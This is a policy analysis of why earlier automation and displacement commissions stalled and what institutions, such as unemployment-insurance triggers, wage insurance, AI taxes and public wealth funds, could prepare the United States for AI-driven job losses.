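| The economy recovered | Support for action falls with unemployment and returns when unemployment rises |
| Ordinary demand policy seemed sufficient | Governments with a different diagnosis do more for displaced workers |
| The search for consensus removed hard questions | Reports are vaguest where members disagreed, and successful commissions care less about agreement |
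| No agency or budget owned the result | Proposals with a department or legislator behind them survive, and the others lapse |
| The body dissolved when it reported | Bodies that continue, or leave staff behind, achieve more |
| Voters or legislators rejected income without work | Income floors fail even when they are complete, while aid tied to work, age or disability passes |

### Was a plan needed at all?

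An official of the late 1960s could have argued that nothing had stalled, because the unemployment people feared had not come and the country needed no plan for it. This is a serious argument, since the automation commission's diagnosis was right for the ten years it studied. Congress did not fail to plan when it ignored the Triple Revolution committee's wrong forecast, because a permanent income system for a permanently jobless class would have meant heavy spending on a problem that did not exist.

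The timing of American laws also supports this view. The Senate voted down public jobs in 1967, when unemployment was below 4 percent, and Congress approved them in 1971, when it was about 6 percent. Congress could evidently improvise when jobs became scarce, but it was slow. Nixon signed the 1971 law eight months after the recession ended, when unemployment was still close to its peak.

The argument is weaker for Britain and Australia, where unemployment was high or rising when the inquiries reported and the governments still did little for people who lost their jobs. It also applies only to technological unemployment. Displacement continued in good years, and the workers at Armour and Studebaker needed help whatever the national unemployment rate was.

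The American Interest makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Americans stopped discussing automation too soon. Vietnam and civil rights took over public debate in the mid-1960s. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, turned attention to pollution and scarce resources. By the time mid-level wages began to lag in the mid-1970s, few people were still talking about automation, and politicians found it easier to blame Japan.

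This criticism fits wages better than jobs. American factory jobs did not peak until 1979, and their steepest fall came after 2000, from about 17 million to under 12 million in ten years. A commission told to look ten years ahead could not have planned for that. But a permanent program for workers displaced for any reason would still have been running, and it might have helped the many whom trade assistance missed. The country therefore did not need the plan that "The Triple Revolution" called for, but it could have used a more modest one.

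### What the failed efforts reveal

The commission blamed unemployment on weak demand. Since Congress had already cut taxes to raise demand, American officials had a reason to treat the commission's other proposals as optional. The commission did not consider them optional, least of all its proposal for public jobs. Economists also disagreed about the diagnosis more than the commission's report suggests, and McGee describes their advice to the Johnson administration as "heavily contested". Yet the British and French inquiries, which stressed competitiveness instead of demand, proposed even less for displaced workers. Like the American commission, they expected growth to create the new jobs.

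Nixon's Family Assistance Plan is the best evidence that legislators rejected income without work. The bill was complete and still failed, while Congress enacted narrower aid for people it did not expect to work and for low-paid parents. This explanation covers only the income proposals, not ideas such as a computerized job network, which nobody opposed for rewarding idleness.

The history of pension insurance suggests that it matters who champions a proposal. Javits and his allies in Congress backed pension insurance, whereas only a union backed the tax credit fund for displaced workers.

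There is little evidence that these efforts failed because the bodies behind them dissolved. The 1955 subcommittee belonged to a permanent committee of Congress, and Kennedy's labor-management committee was still meeting two years after its first report. Neither achieved more than the 1966 commission, which did dissolve.

Australia's temporary income support does not fit any of the six explanations well. The benefit was definite and temporary, and unemployment was high when ministers put it off. The government may not have wanted what its advisers recommended.

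### How often commissions succeed

These failures would mean little if almost every commission failed. The political scientist Tama reviews the research on how often commissions succeed in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*. In the first systematic study, published in 1975, Thomas Wolanin found that Congress or the executive branch had acted on an important recommendation from about half of the 99 commissions he examined.

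Amy Zegart reached a gloomier conclusion when she studied twelve commissions that examined American intelligence and counterterrorism in the decade after 1991. Most agreed that reform was needed, but by September 11, 2001, the government had not carried out the vast majority of the proposals for intelligence reform (Dahl, 2020, *Too Soon for a Coronavirus Commission*).

The two results are compatible because Wolanin counted commissions and Zegart counted proposals. Suppose ten commissions make 20 proposals each, and the government adopts one important proposal from each of five commissions. Half of the commissions have succeeded, but 195 of the 200 proposals have failed. The automation commission might count as a success by Wolanin's measure, although it probably did not cause the laws that followed.

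Tama tried to explain the differences with data on all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Three conditions made a commission more likely to change policy:

- **A crisis.** A disaster or scandal makes it hard for politicians to defend the existing policy.
- **Creation by the executive branch.** Presidents appoint members faster than Congress does, so the commission can finish while the pressure lasts.
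- **A narrow task.** Members find it easier to agree and to campaign for a few proposals.

Surprisingly, commissions that politicians create to deflect pressure tend to produce more reform than those they create to advance a policy, because the pressure is real.

Tama uses one case to argue that a commission can produce reforms that a crisis alone would not. In 2004, after inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President George W. Bush appointed a commission that proposed moving parts of the FBI and the Justice Department into new national security units. The FBI's director opposed the change at the bureau, but the White House ordered agencies to explain how they would carry out each proposal, and an adviser met with them frequently to press them. A Justice Department official told Tama that the reforms "wouldn't have happened but for the commission". A senior FBI official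 agreed, and that testimony is more credible because the bureau had resisted.

The three conditions are tendencies, not rules. Johnson created the commission on the 1967 riots by executive order during a crisis, and its report sold more than two million copies, but *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) finds that it produced no significant change in policy. A neglected report can also influence policy later. In January 2001 a commission on national security warned of a direct attack on American soil, and hardly anyone noticed. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman turned the commission's main proposal into a bill, and in 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security.

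The automation commission met none of the three conditions. Congress created it by law, it had five broad tasks, and it followed years of high unemployment rather than a sudden disaster. Judging by Tama's evidence, it was always unlikely to have much influence. But that evidence comes from national security, where Tama thinks reform is easier because it seldom affects people's standard of living directly.

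### Social Security and the threat of unpaid benefits

The Social Security commission of 1981–83 did deal with living standards. Social Security pays pensions from trust funds, and it cannot pay full benefits on time when a fund is empty. In April 1982 its trustees projected that the retirement fund would run out by July 1983. By the end of 1982 the fund was borrowing from two other trust funds to pay pensions through June 1983.

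President Reagan had created the commission by executive order in December 1981, after the public rejected his plan for cutting benefits. He, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House each chose five members, and Reagan made the economist Alan Greenspan chairman. Seven of the fifteen members sat in Congress. By November 1982 the commission had agreed on how much money the program needed, but at its last formal meeting, on December 10, it still had no package of measures to provide it.

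Huston and Nuschler (2022), in *Social Security*, describe how Senator Bob Dole, a Republican member, called for modest steps in a newspaper article, and Moynihan suggested to him that they try again. They brought in Robert Ball, a former head of Social Security, and then Greenspan and Representative Barber Conable. This "gang of five" negotiated partly in secret with White House officials. Reagan and the Speaker, Tip O'Neill, followed the talks but did not publicly commit until the last day.

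Twelve members endorsed the result, which relied about equally on higher revenue and lower benefits. It covered about two-thirds of the projected long-term shortfall. The House then considered two ways to cover the rest. It voted 228 to 202 to raise the full retirement age gradually from 65 to 67, and rejected a higher payroll tax. Reagan signed the law on April 20, 1983, three months after the commission reported.

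The members had left the hardest third of the problem unsolved, but Congress knew how much remained to be solved and had specific options to choose from. When the automation commission could not agree on working hours, it gave Congress no options. Consensus was therefore not the main difference between the two bodies.

In *The Greenspan Commission*, Ball warns against treating the episode as a model. He argues that the commission deadlocked and a few negotiators worked around it, and concludes that "a commission is no substitute for principled commitment". He was one of those negotiators, but the dates support his account. The commission still helped, because it had settled the size of the shortfall and gave both parties political cover.

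Later commissions took up the same problem without the deadline. In 2001 a sixteen-member commission appointed by George W. Bush unanimously approved three plans that included private accounts. In 2010 eleven of the eighteen members of a fiscal commission backed a plan that included changes to Social Security. Congress did not act on either commission's Social Security proposals. At the time, the trustees expected the money to last for decades, so members of Congress could reject the proposals without stopping anyone's pension.

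### Base closures that took effect by default

In 1977 Congress required the Pentagon to complete long studies before it closed a large military base, and this effectively stopped such closures. Many members wanted a more efficient military but also wanted to protect the base in their own district. In 1988 Congress passed a law to get around this problem, and it later refined the procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* describes how it worked in later rounds:

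1. The secretary of defense proposed a list of closures, using published criteria, and GAO checked the data.
2. An independent commission held hearings, visited bases, and could add or remove items.
3. The president either accepted the whole list or returned it to the commission.
4. Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list. If it did not, the closures went ahead.
5. The Pentagon had to start within two years and finish within six.

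Members could vote against the list to please their constituents, and it would still go through if most of their colleagues accepted it. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against a resolution to block the closures. Tama leaves these commissions out of his study because their lists had legal force, which ordinary advice lacks.

The procedure has limits. The Pentagon says the five rounds of closures save $12 billion a year, but GAO has found its estimates unreliable, and the commission for the 2005 round called the original forecast "vastly overestimated". Congress also has to agree to bind itself each time, and it refused the Pentagon's requests for another round every year from 2013 to 2017. The method suits a list of separate items that an agency already has the means to carry out, whereas a new benefit for displaced workers would also need continuing funding.

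### Facts before proposals in British pensions

Tony Blair's government created the Pensions Commission in December 2002, and it succeeded without a sudden crisis or a department already in charge of the problem. Companies were closing their traditional pension plans and people were saving too little, but no fund was about to run out and the consequences lay decades ahead. No department was responsible for retirement incomes as a whole.

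The commission had three members: Adair Turner, a former management consultant; John Hills, an academic; and Jeannie Drake, a trade unionist. The Treasury, the finance ministry, agreed to the commission only if it did not examine the state pension. The members won permission to study how the state pension affected private saving, which brought the state pension back into their work.

The Institute for Government's *Pensions Commission policy reunion* (2010) records how the participants explained their success. The commission's first report, in 2004, gave only facts. The commission found that more than half of private-sector workers were relying on the state pension alone, and that small employers' pension plans were so expensive to run that fees could consume 30 percent of a worker's pension. Its members explained these findings to employers, unions and the public before proposing anything.

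Their second report, in November 2005, asked each side to give something up. Employers would automatically enroll workers in a pension and contribute to it, unless the worker opted out. Unions would accept a state pension age that rose to 68. The Treasury would let the state pension rise with earnings again. Blair spent five or six hours a week on the proposals, and a team in the pensions department had been preparing to handle them while the commission was still working.

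Parliament passed the main reforms in 2007 and 2008, and employers began enrolling people in 2012, under a different government. The share of workers with a private pension rose from 47 percent that year to 76 percent in 2018, according to Massala and Pearce's *How to develop and implement reform that lasts*. *Statecraft and incremental change* credits cross-party support and gradual introduction with helping the reforms survive the financial crisis.

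The reforms did less to increase the amount each person saves. Actuarial Post's *Expectations vs realities of the Turner Commission* reports that contribution levels have not changed since enrollment began, and that many savers are not on course for an adequate pension. The government has since revived the commission, with Drake as chair, to work on this problem.

### Draft laws for the yearly defense bill

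Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 without a disaster or scandal to prompt it. The commission began sending recommendations to Congress and the White House in 2019, before it issued its *Final Report*. The report came with draft laws and executive orders, so a legislator who liked an idea did not have to write the bill.

The commission also had a suitable bill for its drafts. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, and members attach many smaller measures to it. The commission counted more than 19 of its recommendations, large and small, in the act for fiscal year 2021, ExecutiveGov reported. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the same yearly bill. Labor policy has no equivalent bill. Congress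 funds the Labor Department every year, but its rules discourage members from writing new programs into spending bills.

After the final report in March 2021, the commission spent its last six months working on implementation, and it dissolved that October. In *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* (ETO AGORA), Congress then required the secretary of defense to answer each recommendation that concerned the department, in yearly reports over two years. The law did not force the department to act on a proposal, but the secretary had to give either a timetable and the resources needed or the reason for refusing it. SCSP then took up the commission's work.

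A similar commission, on cybersecurity, shows why continuing staff can matter. Congress enacted 25 of its proposals in the same 2021 defense act, according to Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. The commission's successor, CSC 2.0 (2025), still checks all 82 original recommendations every year. It judged that the government had fully implemented 48 percent of them by 2024 but only about 35 percent by 2025, because nearly a quarter of the completed reforms had lost that status. Without the yearly check, few people would have noticed the reversal.

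### Did the successful commissions have easier problems?

The commissions that succeeded had some advantages. Greenspan's members could calculate the shortfall and the effect of each remedy, while the automation commission first had to ask whether its problem existed. The AI commission mostly asked the government to spend money and reorganize itself, which threatened few voters. Steve Webb, the minister who introduced automatic enrollment, has warned against assuming that a commission can fix any pension problem. In Professional Adviser's *The five lessons of AE*, he said the Turner commission had "a lot of very special factors".

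But cutting pensions and closing bases are hard problems too. The best evidence comes from comparing attempts at the same problem. Social Security reform succeeded in 1983 under a deadline and failed in 2001 and 2010 without one. Congress blocked base closures before 1988, allowed them when it had bound itself in advance, and refused them again after 2005. Other things changed between these attempts, including how far apart the parties were, but the basic problems did not. So the way a proposal reaches a decision matters, as well as the difficulty of the problem.

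The British case is the most relevant to automation, because the harm was gradual and experts had to establish it before anyone would act. But Turner's commission could measure how many people were saving, and population forecasts are fairly reliable. Nobody in 1966 had comparable evidence about future job losses, and the record of forecasts since then suggests that such evidence would be hard to produce.

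The table checks ten cases against the six explanations. "Yes" means the obstacle was present, and a dash means it does not apply. The first six efforts stalled, and the last four led to action. Ownership separates the two groups best and dissolution worst. Every success had an agency able to carry out the result, and most of the failures did not. The Family Assistance Plan also had one but still failed, so having such an agency is not enough. The four successes were chosen because they succeeded, so the table cannot show how often their methods work.

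| Case | Little pressure to act | Demand policy seemed enough | Hard questions left out | No owner or budget | No staff afterward | Income without work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional subcommittee, 1955 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Labor-management committee, 1962 | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Triple Revolution, 1964 | Soon | Yes, to officials | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
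| Automation commission, 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Family Assistance Plan, 1969–72 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Myers income support, 1980 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Greenspan commission, 1981–83 | No | – | Partly | No | Yes | – |
| Base closures, 1988–2005 | No | – | No | No | Yes | – |
| UK Pensions Commission, 2002–05 | Partly | – | Partly | Only at first | No | – |
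| AI security commission, 2018–21 | No | – | Unclear | No | No | – |

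## Institutions that could produce a credible plan now

By June 2026 Americans had many proposals for dealing with AI's effects on jobs, but Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) said that together they made "a soup, not a plan". Turning them into a plan is hard because forecasts of job losses differ by millions and Congress often acts after the worst of a recession is over.

Congress could deal with both by passing a law now, with its larger parts taking effect only when the evidence arrives. It needs triggers, committed money, a standing body with its own data, an agency able to pay people, and a schedule for reviewing the results.

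Brookings sorts the existing proposals into four groups:

- **Brakes** slow automation to buy time. In 2025, for example, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals.
- **Steers** influence what workers and employers choose, such as by recruiting more people into nursing and the building trades.
- **Buffers** reduce the harm to people who lose work, through unemployment insurance or retraining.
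- **Shifts** change the role of paid work itself, through a shorter working week or public ownership of some of the wealth AI creates.

This framework is useful because people often argue about proposals that solve different problems. Retraining does not slow a company's automation, and a ban on AI teachers does not help a dismissed bank clerk. But the framework does not assign tasks, money or dates, so it can only help organize a plan.

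### A standing body with its own data

In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a small government unit to track AI through the economy, sector by sector. The unit would test whether existing institutions could handle a shock and report the early signals that should trigger a policy. Anthropic compares it to the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created in 1946 to help manage the postwar economy.

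The main objection to such a unit is that nobody can yet measure what it would have to monitor. Brookings says that all current trackers rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations exposed to AI. Equitable Growth's research review, *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026), also found that AI's effects are difficult to measure. Anthropic proposes requiring AI developers, including itself, and other companies to report how they use AI and how their workforces change. Those reports would show how fast AI is spreading, but they could not prove why a particular person lost a job.

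The unit could still be useful without that proof. If the government helps displaced workers whatever the cause, officials mainly need to know how many people are losing work, in which occupations and places, and how long they stay unemployed.

Independence may be harder to secure than data. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report in 2025, and a unit inside the White House would be even easier to silence. Congress could instead put the unit in GAO, its own audit office. The head of GAO serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them.

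### When a trigger would fire

In *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the SCSP–NVIDIA task force recommended triggers for expanding support to workers. To write a trigger into law, Congress would have to choose a measure, a threshold, a response and a rule for stopping. The choice of measure can change when the response starts by more than a year.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and three other Democrats released a bill with one such threshold in October 2026. Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent. The usual maximum is 26 weeks.

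The Sahm rule measures a rise in unemployment instead of its level. The economist Claudia Sahm designed it in 2019 to start automatic payments to households early in a recession. The rule is triggered when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest point in the past year.

Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.5 percent for a year and then rises by 0.2 points a month.

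| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Rise above the past year's low | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 | |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.6% | 0.1 | |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0.2 | |
| 3 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 0.4 | |
| 4 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 0.6 | Sahm rule fires |
| 20 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 2.4 | Bill's threshold |

The 16 months between the two signals would matter a great deal to the first people to lose their jobs. Someone dismissed in month 1 would use up 26 weeks of benefits in month 7, more than a year before the 8.5 percent threshold was reached. The permanent program that Congress created in 1970 might add some weeks, but Anthropic notes that the program's triggers can activate late and unevenly from state to state. The bill's 8.5 percent threshold may also be only its highest tier, since a 2025 version of the same reform added weeks of benefits in tiers, according to congress.wiki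 (2025).

Early triggers produce more false alarms. The Sahm rule fired in the summer of 2024, when unemployment reached about 4.3 percent, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work, and employers had not begun mass layoffs.

An early trigger is safer for extended unemployment benefits than for universal payments, because a false alarm costs less. Suppose the trigger gives 13 more weeks of benefits to people who have used up their first 26. If 300,000 people qualify and receive $450 a week, a false alarm costs about $1.8 billion, and the money still goes to people without jobs. Sahm originally proposed payments to nearly everyone, worth 0.7 percent of GDP, or more than $200 billion today.

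The Sahm rule can also miss a slow rise in unemployment, which matters for AI. If unemployment rises by 0.04 points a month, the three-month average is never more than 0.48 points above its low of the past year. The rule requires 0.5, so it would never trigger, even as unemployment went from 4.5 to 6.9 percent over five years. The rule also switches off too soon. If unemployment in the example stopped rising at 8.5 percent and stayed there, the signal would disappear within a year, because the low of the past year would also be high. Congress could avoid both problems by starting benefits when unemployment either rises fast or reaches a high level, and ending them only after it has been low for several months.

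National figures can miss a disaster in one occupation. Suppose 500,000 of the 1.5 million people in an occupation lose their jobs within a year and none finds another. In a labor force of about 170 million, this raises the national unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points, too little to set off any of these triggers. A separate trigger could use claims for unemployment benefits, since state offices record each claimant's occupation. But graduates who can't find work haven't been laid off and often can't claim benefits, so officials would also need to track job vacancies. The government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households is too small to track a single occupation, because it reaches only a few hundred people in an occupation of 1.5 million.

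The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work, which causes a larger error. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe four long-term scenarios for AI. In the most severe, unemployment gradually rises by 2 points and the share of people working or seeking work falls by 4 points. Starting from 4.5 percent, the unemployment rate would end at about 6.5 percent. It would never reach 8.5 percent and would rise too slowly to trigger the Sahm rule, even though the economists call this scenario "major permanent job displacement". A law meant to cover such a case needs a measure like the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job.

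Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its main signal but would also watch wages, labor force participation, and labor's share of national income. It suggests different measures at about 5 percent unemployment, about 10 percent, and a level that Fortune (2026) describes as unspecified and "unprecedented". In the example, unemployment would pass 10 percent in month 28. Because the highest threshold has no number, it could not trigger the worst-case measures automatically, and they would still need a new vote.

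### Unemployment benefits and the agencies that pay them

Wyden's bill would change ordinary unemployment insurance as well as benefits in a downturn. Under the Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace at least 75 percent of former pay, up to a maximum set by the state. That maximum could not be lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The standards would apply by January 1, 2028.

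An office worker who earned $80,000 a year made about $1,540 a week. Seventy-five percent of that is about $1,150, but a state where the average wage is $1,400 a week could limit the benefit to about $930. That would replace 60 percent of the worker's former pay, while the $1,000 a month that OpenResearch tested would replace 15 percent.

The bill also includes a "jobseeker's allowance" for gig workers and others whom the regular system leaves out. In the 2023 version, the allowance was $250 a week and also covered people looking for their first job (Senate Finance Committee, 2023). That coverage would help the young graduates whose prospects worry economists most, though few of them could live on $250 a week.

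The bill would make funding for extended benefits more secure. States currently pay half the cost, according to Senator Bennet's office (2025), and a recession reduces their revenue just as more people need help. Under the bill, the federal government would pay the full cost, and the benefits would be exempt from automatic budget cuts.

Wyden would raise money for displaced workers through a separate bill, announced in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). It would put an excise tax on data center operators and end several of their tax breaks, including research credits and fast write-offs for new equipment. The revenue would depend on data centers in the United States, so it may not rise with job losses, which depend on how employers use AI. An employer can dismiss workers and buy AI services that run on computers abroad. Congress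 could also pass the benefits without the tax.

The payment offices are the weakest part of the unemployment insurance system. In 2023, benefits reached fewer than 13% of unemployed people in Florida, Kentucky, North Carolina and Virginia, according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. During the pandemic, many states' computers could not handle the volume of claims, according to Anthropic. Those states took months to start paying emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Raising benefits will not help people whose claims these offices reject or pay late.

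*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining instead. Unions would gain contact with workers across the country and might help them claim benefits that a state office makes hard to get. But unions represent few private-sector workers and would have to build a national payment system almost from scratch. They are better suited to advising workers than to handling an emergency in the next few years.

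The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, by Mary Beech, also starts from unemployment insurance. It recommends larger and longer benefits, common eligibility rules, better data, and employer incentives that do not discourage claims. Beech is wary of a separate program for AI because officials would have to decide who qualifies and Congress would have to keep renewing it. Wyden's bill includes such a program, Transition Wages, which would give people displaced by technology up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. Like trade assistance, it would face the problem of proving what caused each job loss. Congress could avoid this by offering the extra weeks to anyone who has permanently lost a job and enrolls in training.

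### Transition insurance

Unemployment benefits usually end when someone finds a job, even if it pays much less than the old one. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out the details and costs of a new kind of protection against disruption by AI. Litan has long favored insuring workers against lost earnings, and one of his earlier proposals gives an idea of the scale. In 2005, he and two Brookings colleagues suggested that the government pay long-serving displaced workers half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 a year for two years.

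The 2005 proposal put the program's cost at about $25 a year for each American worker. Prices have risen by about two-thirds since then, so the same program would now cost roughly $7 billion a year. It would cost far more in a large shock. If AI pushed 2 million people a year from $80,000 jobs into $60,000 jobs, each would receive $10,000 a year for two years under the 2005 terms, and the yearly cost would reach $40 billion.

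The American evidence on wage insurance is good. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites an estimate that wage insurance for older workers in trade assistance raised their chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent. Anthropic, which also supports wage insurance, notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The program for older workers was also small, and it succeeded in labor markets that still had jobs. Wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find work, so it suits a difficult transition but not a lasting shortage of jobs.

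### Review without an expiry date

A plan written before the evidence arrives will contain mistakes that someone has to correct. Anthropic has set up a research fund because economists still lack evidence on which measures would work in an economy changed by AI. Under Anthropic's framework, the government would use the time each set of measures provides to judge whether it needs the next set. Anthropic expects some of the early measures to be phased out if the need for labor falls permanently, because help that depends on having a job could then make matters worse.

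A review date can become an expiry date. Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed in 2022 because Congress did not renew it, and few legislators had to vote against it. Congress could separate review from expiry by having GAO report on the program every two years and requiring the Labor Department to respond to each recommendation. Benefits would continue until Congress voted to change them. Workers would not lose benefits because Congress failed to act, but a bad program would be harder to end.

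### If the need for labor falls for good

Workers who are displaced temporarily need income and help finding another job. If AI permanently reduces the need for human work, many people will not find one. A government cannot be sure at first which is happening. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) suggests preparing for both with two programs. One would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The other would tax the digital sector to pay everyone a small "Digital Dividend", which Congress could increase if jobs stayed scarce.

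The main advantage of starting small is that the government would already have a list of recipients and a tested way to pay them. But even $100 a year for each of about 270 million adults would cost $27 billion, and most of it would go to people with jobs. At $12,000 a year, the cost would be $3.2 trillion, about three-fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025.

Growth from AI would not automatically provide this money. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, AI makes the economy 16 percent larger after 30 years and everyone's income rises in proportion. Federal debt ends up lower by 39 percentage points of GDP than it otherwise would be. But 30 of those points come from the assumption that spending on benefits and public services grows more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue as a share of GDP. In the most severe scenario, all the gains go to capital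 owners in the richest fifth. Payroll taxes on wages supply about a third of federal revenue, so the government would need to collect more from capital just to keep its current income.

The table compares several possible sources. The amounts for the tax on AI and the wealth fund are illustrative because neither has an agreed size.

| Source | Assumption | Revenue per year | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
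| Tax on AI providers | 10% of $200 billion in sales | $20 billion | $74 |
| Corporate income tax | Rate one point higher | About $14 billion | About $50 |
| Public wealth fund | 4% payout from $1 trillion | $40 billion | $148 |
| Tax on company shares and land | 2.5% of value, after ten years of growth | About $3.4 trillion | About $12,600 |

Only the last of these could pay for a basic income. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed it in 2021, and it depends on his assumption that companies and land would double in value within a decade. The tax would take half the return on a share that returns 5 percent a year, which would give investors a strong reason to put their money elsewhere. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills 2025) adds a trigger. The tax would begin only if an index of job disruption rose far enough, so Congress could pass it before anyone had to pay.

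Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, wants to tax the companies that provide AI, with a higher rate for AI that large corporations use. He argues that revenue would rise as AI use grew, and would arrive even if employers dismissed workers before AI companies made a profit. Both points are right, and the second addresses a weakness of taxes on profits. But the tax would also fall on harmless uses. A hospital would pay it for software that helps radiologists find more cancers, even if the hospital dismissed nobody.

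### Who would control a public wealth fund?

A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets on behalf of citizens and pays out some of the returns. An OpenAI white paper described a fund that would give the public a stake in AI companies, but according to Brookings the paper did not endorse specific proposals. Anthropic had earlier included such funds in a list of ideas for the fastest scenarios, which it also presented as options rather than its own positions. By 2026, however, Anthropic was recommending an investment account for every American, which the government could fund partly with shares in AI companies.

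The accounts would grow too slowly to help soon, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the government put $1,000 in an account today and the money earned 5 percent a year after inflation, the account would hold about $2,650 in 20 years. A public fund has the same problem on a larger scale. To pay each adult $1,000 a year from a 4 percent return, it would need almost $7 trillion.

Someone also has to vote the shares and decide who gets the money. Ministers who control a large stake in AI companies can press those companies to favor the ministers' supporters or districts. They would also be regulating companies whose profits they want to spend. An independent board could reduce this danger, but it would have great economic power without facing voters. Individual accounts spread control among many people, although those in urgent need might sell their shares early and lose the later gains.

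Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Since 2016 its politicians have set the payment below what the original formula would give and used the rest for public services. Voters may prefer schools to larger dividends, but a fund does not guarantee anyone an income unless the law protects the payments as well as the assets.

AI companies have an interest in which proposal wins. A fund that receives a modest number of shares would cost them less than a heavy tax, and could make voters more willing to see their profits grow. That is a reason for Congress to set the terms itself, though it does not make the idea wrong. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that unprecedented unemployment would require new taxes, and expresses less certainty about the right answers in that case.

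### The five questions

| Design | Who acts? | Legal authority? | Money? | Date or signal? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment bill | Labor Department and state offices | A drafted federal law | Federal budget for extended benefits | 8.5% unemployment for 52 weeks | Existing auditors, including GAO |
| Wage insurance | Labor Department and states, as in trade assistance | A new law | Roughly $7 billion a year in ordinary times | A new job at lower pay | Existing auditors |
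| Anthropic's framework | Mostly Congress and federal agencies | New laws, not drafted | No total | About 5% and 10% unemployment, then no number | A new unit would track the economy |
| Tax on AI providers | The Treasury | A new law | Rises with the use of AI | The date it takes effect | Tax auditors |
| Public wealth fund | Not settled | A new law | Shares or taxes, with no agreed size | None | Depends on who controls it |
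| Universal payment | Not settled | A new law | A new tax | Lasting job scarcity, not yet defined | Not settled |

The unemployment bill comes closest to a plan because it builds on existing offices and laws. It has also had persistent sponsors. The Senate Finance Committee (2021) published a draft of the same basic reform in April 2021, and new versions followed in 2023, 2025 and 2026. After five years, the reform still lacks a majority, and Blake reports that the latest version is unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee.

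Designs for handling a lasting fall in employment are much less complete. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies, and the bill makes no provision for someone who will never find another job. Congress could ask its budget office now to publish the cost of a few versions of a universal payment. It need not choose one yet, but it could define the fall in employment that would force a vote on them.

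### The case for waiting

Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, oppose the whole effort. They argue that earlier programs to cushion economic change did little for the workers involved and raised costs for everyone else, and that such programs could now idle millions of people. The record partly supports them. The unemployment feared in the 1960s did not arrive, trade assistance did not reach most of the people it was meant for, and workers who received cash in recent trials worked somewhat less. EconoTimes reports that even the SCSP–NVIDIA task force found that AI had not caused mass unemployment by December 2026.

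Waiting also lets officials learn which workers need help before they spend money on the wrong ones. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* makes the related argument that policies should be targeted and adaptable rather than sweeping, because AI will affect some workers much more than others.

But the argument is stronger against large new programs than against triggers, which cost little if the harm never comes. It also leaves out good results, such as the higher earnings Hyman found among workers who received trade assistance. Anthropic cites studies showing that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work after 2008 and during the pandemic. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* rejects uncertainty as an excuse for delay, a position that is most convincing for help workers would need in any recession.

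Some preparations also take too long to leave until the harm is visible. Congress can raise a benefit in a week if it has to, but a state cannot replace its payment computers that quickly. Better computers, faster data and a tested trigger would be worth having even if AI created as many jobs as it eliminated. A universal income or a fund worth trillions of dollars would be a much more expensive mistake if it proved unnecessary, so Congress has good reason to wait for evidence of a lasting fall in employment before starting either.
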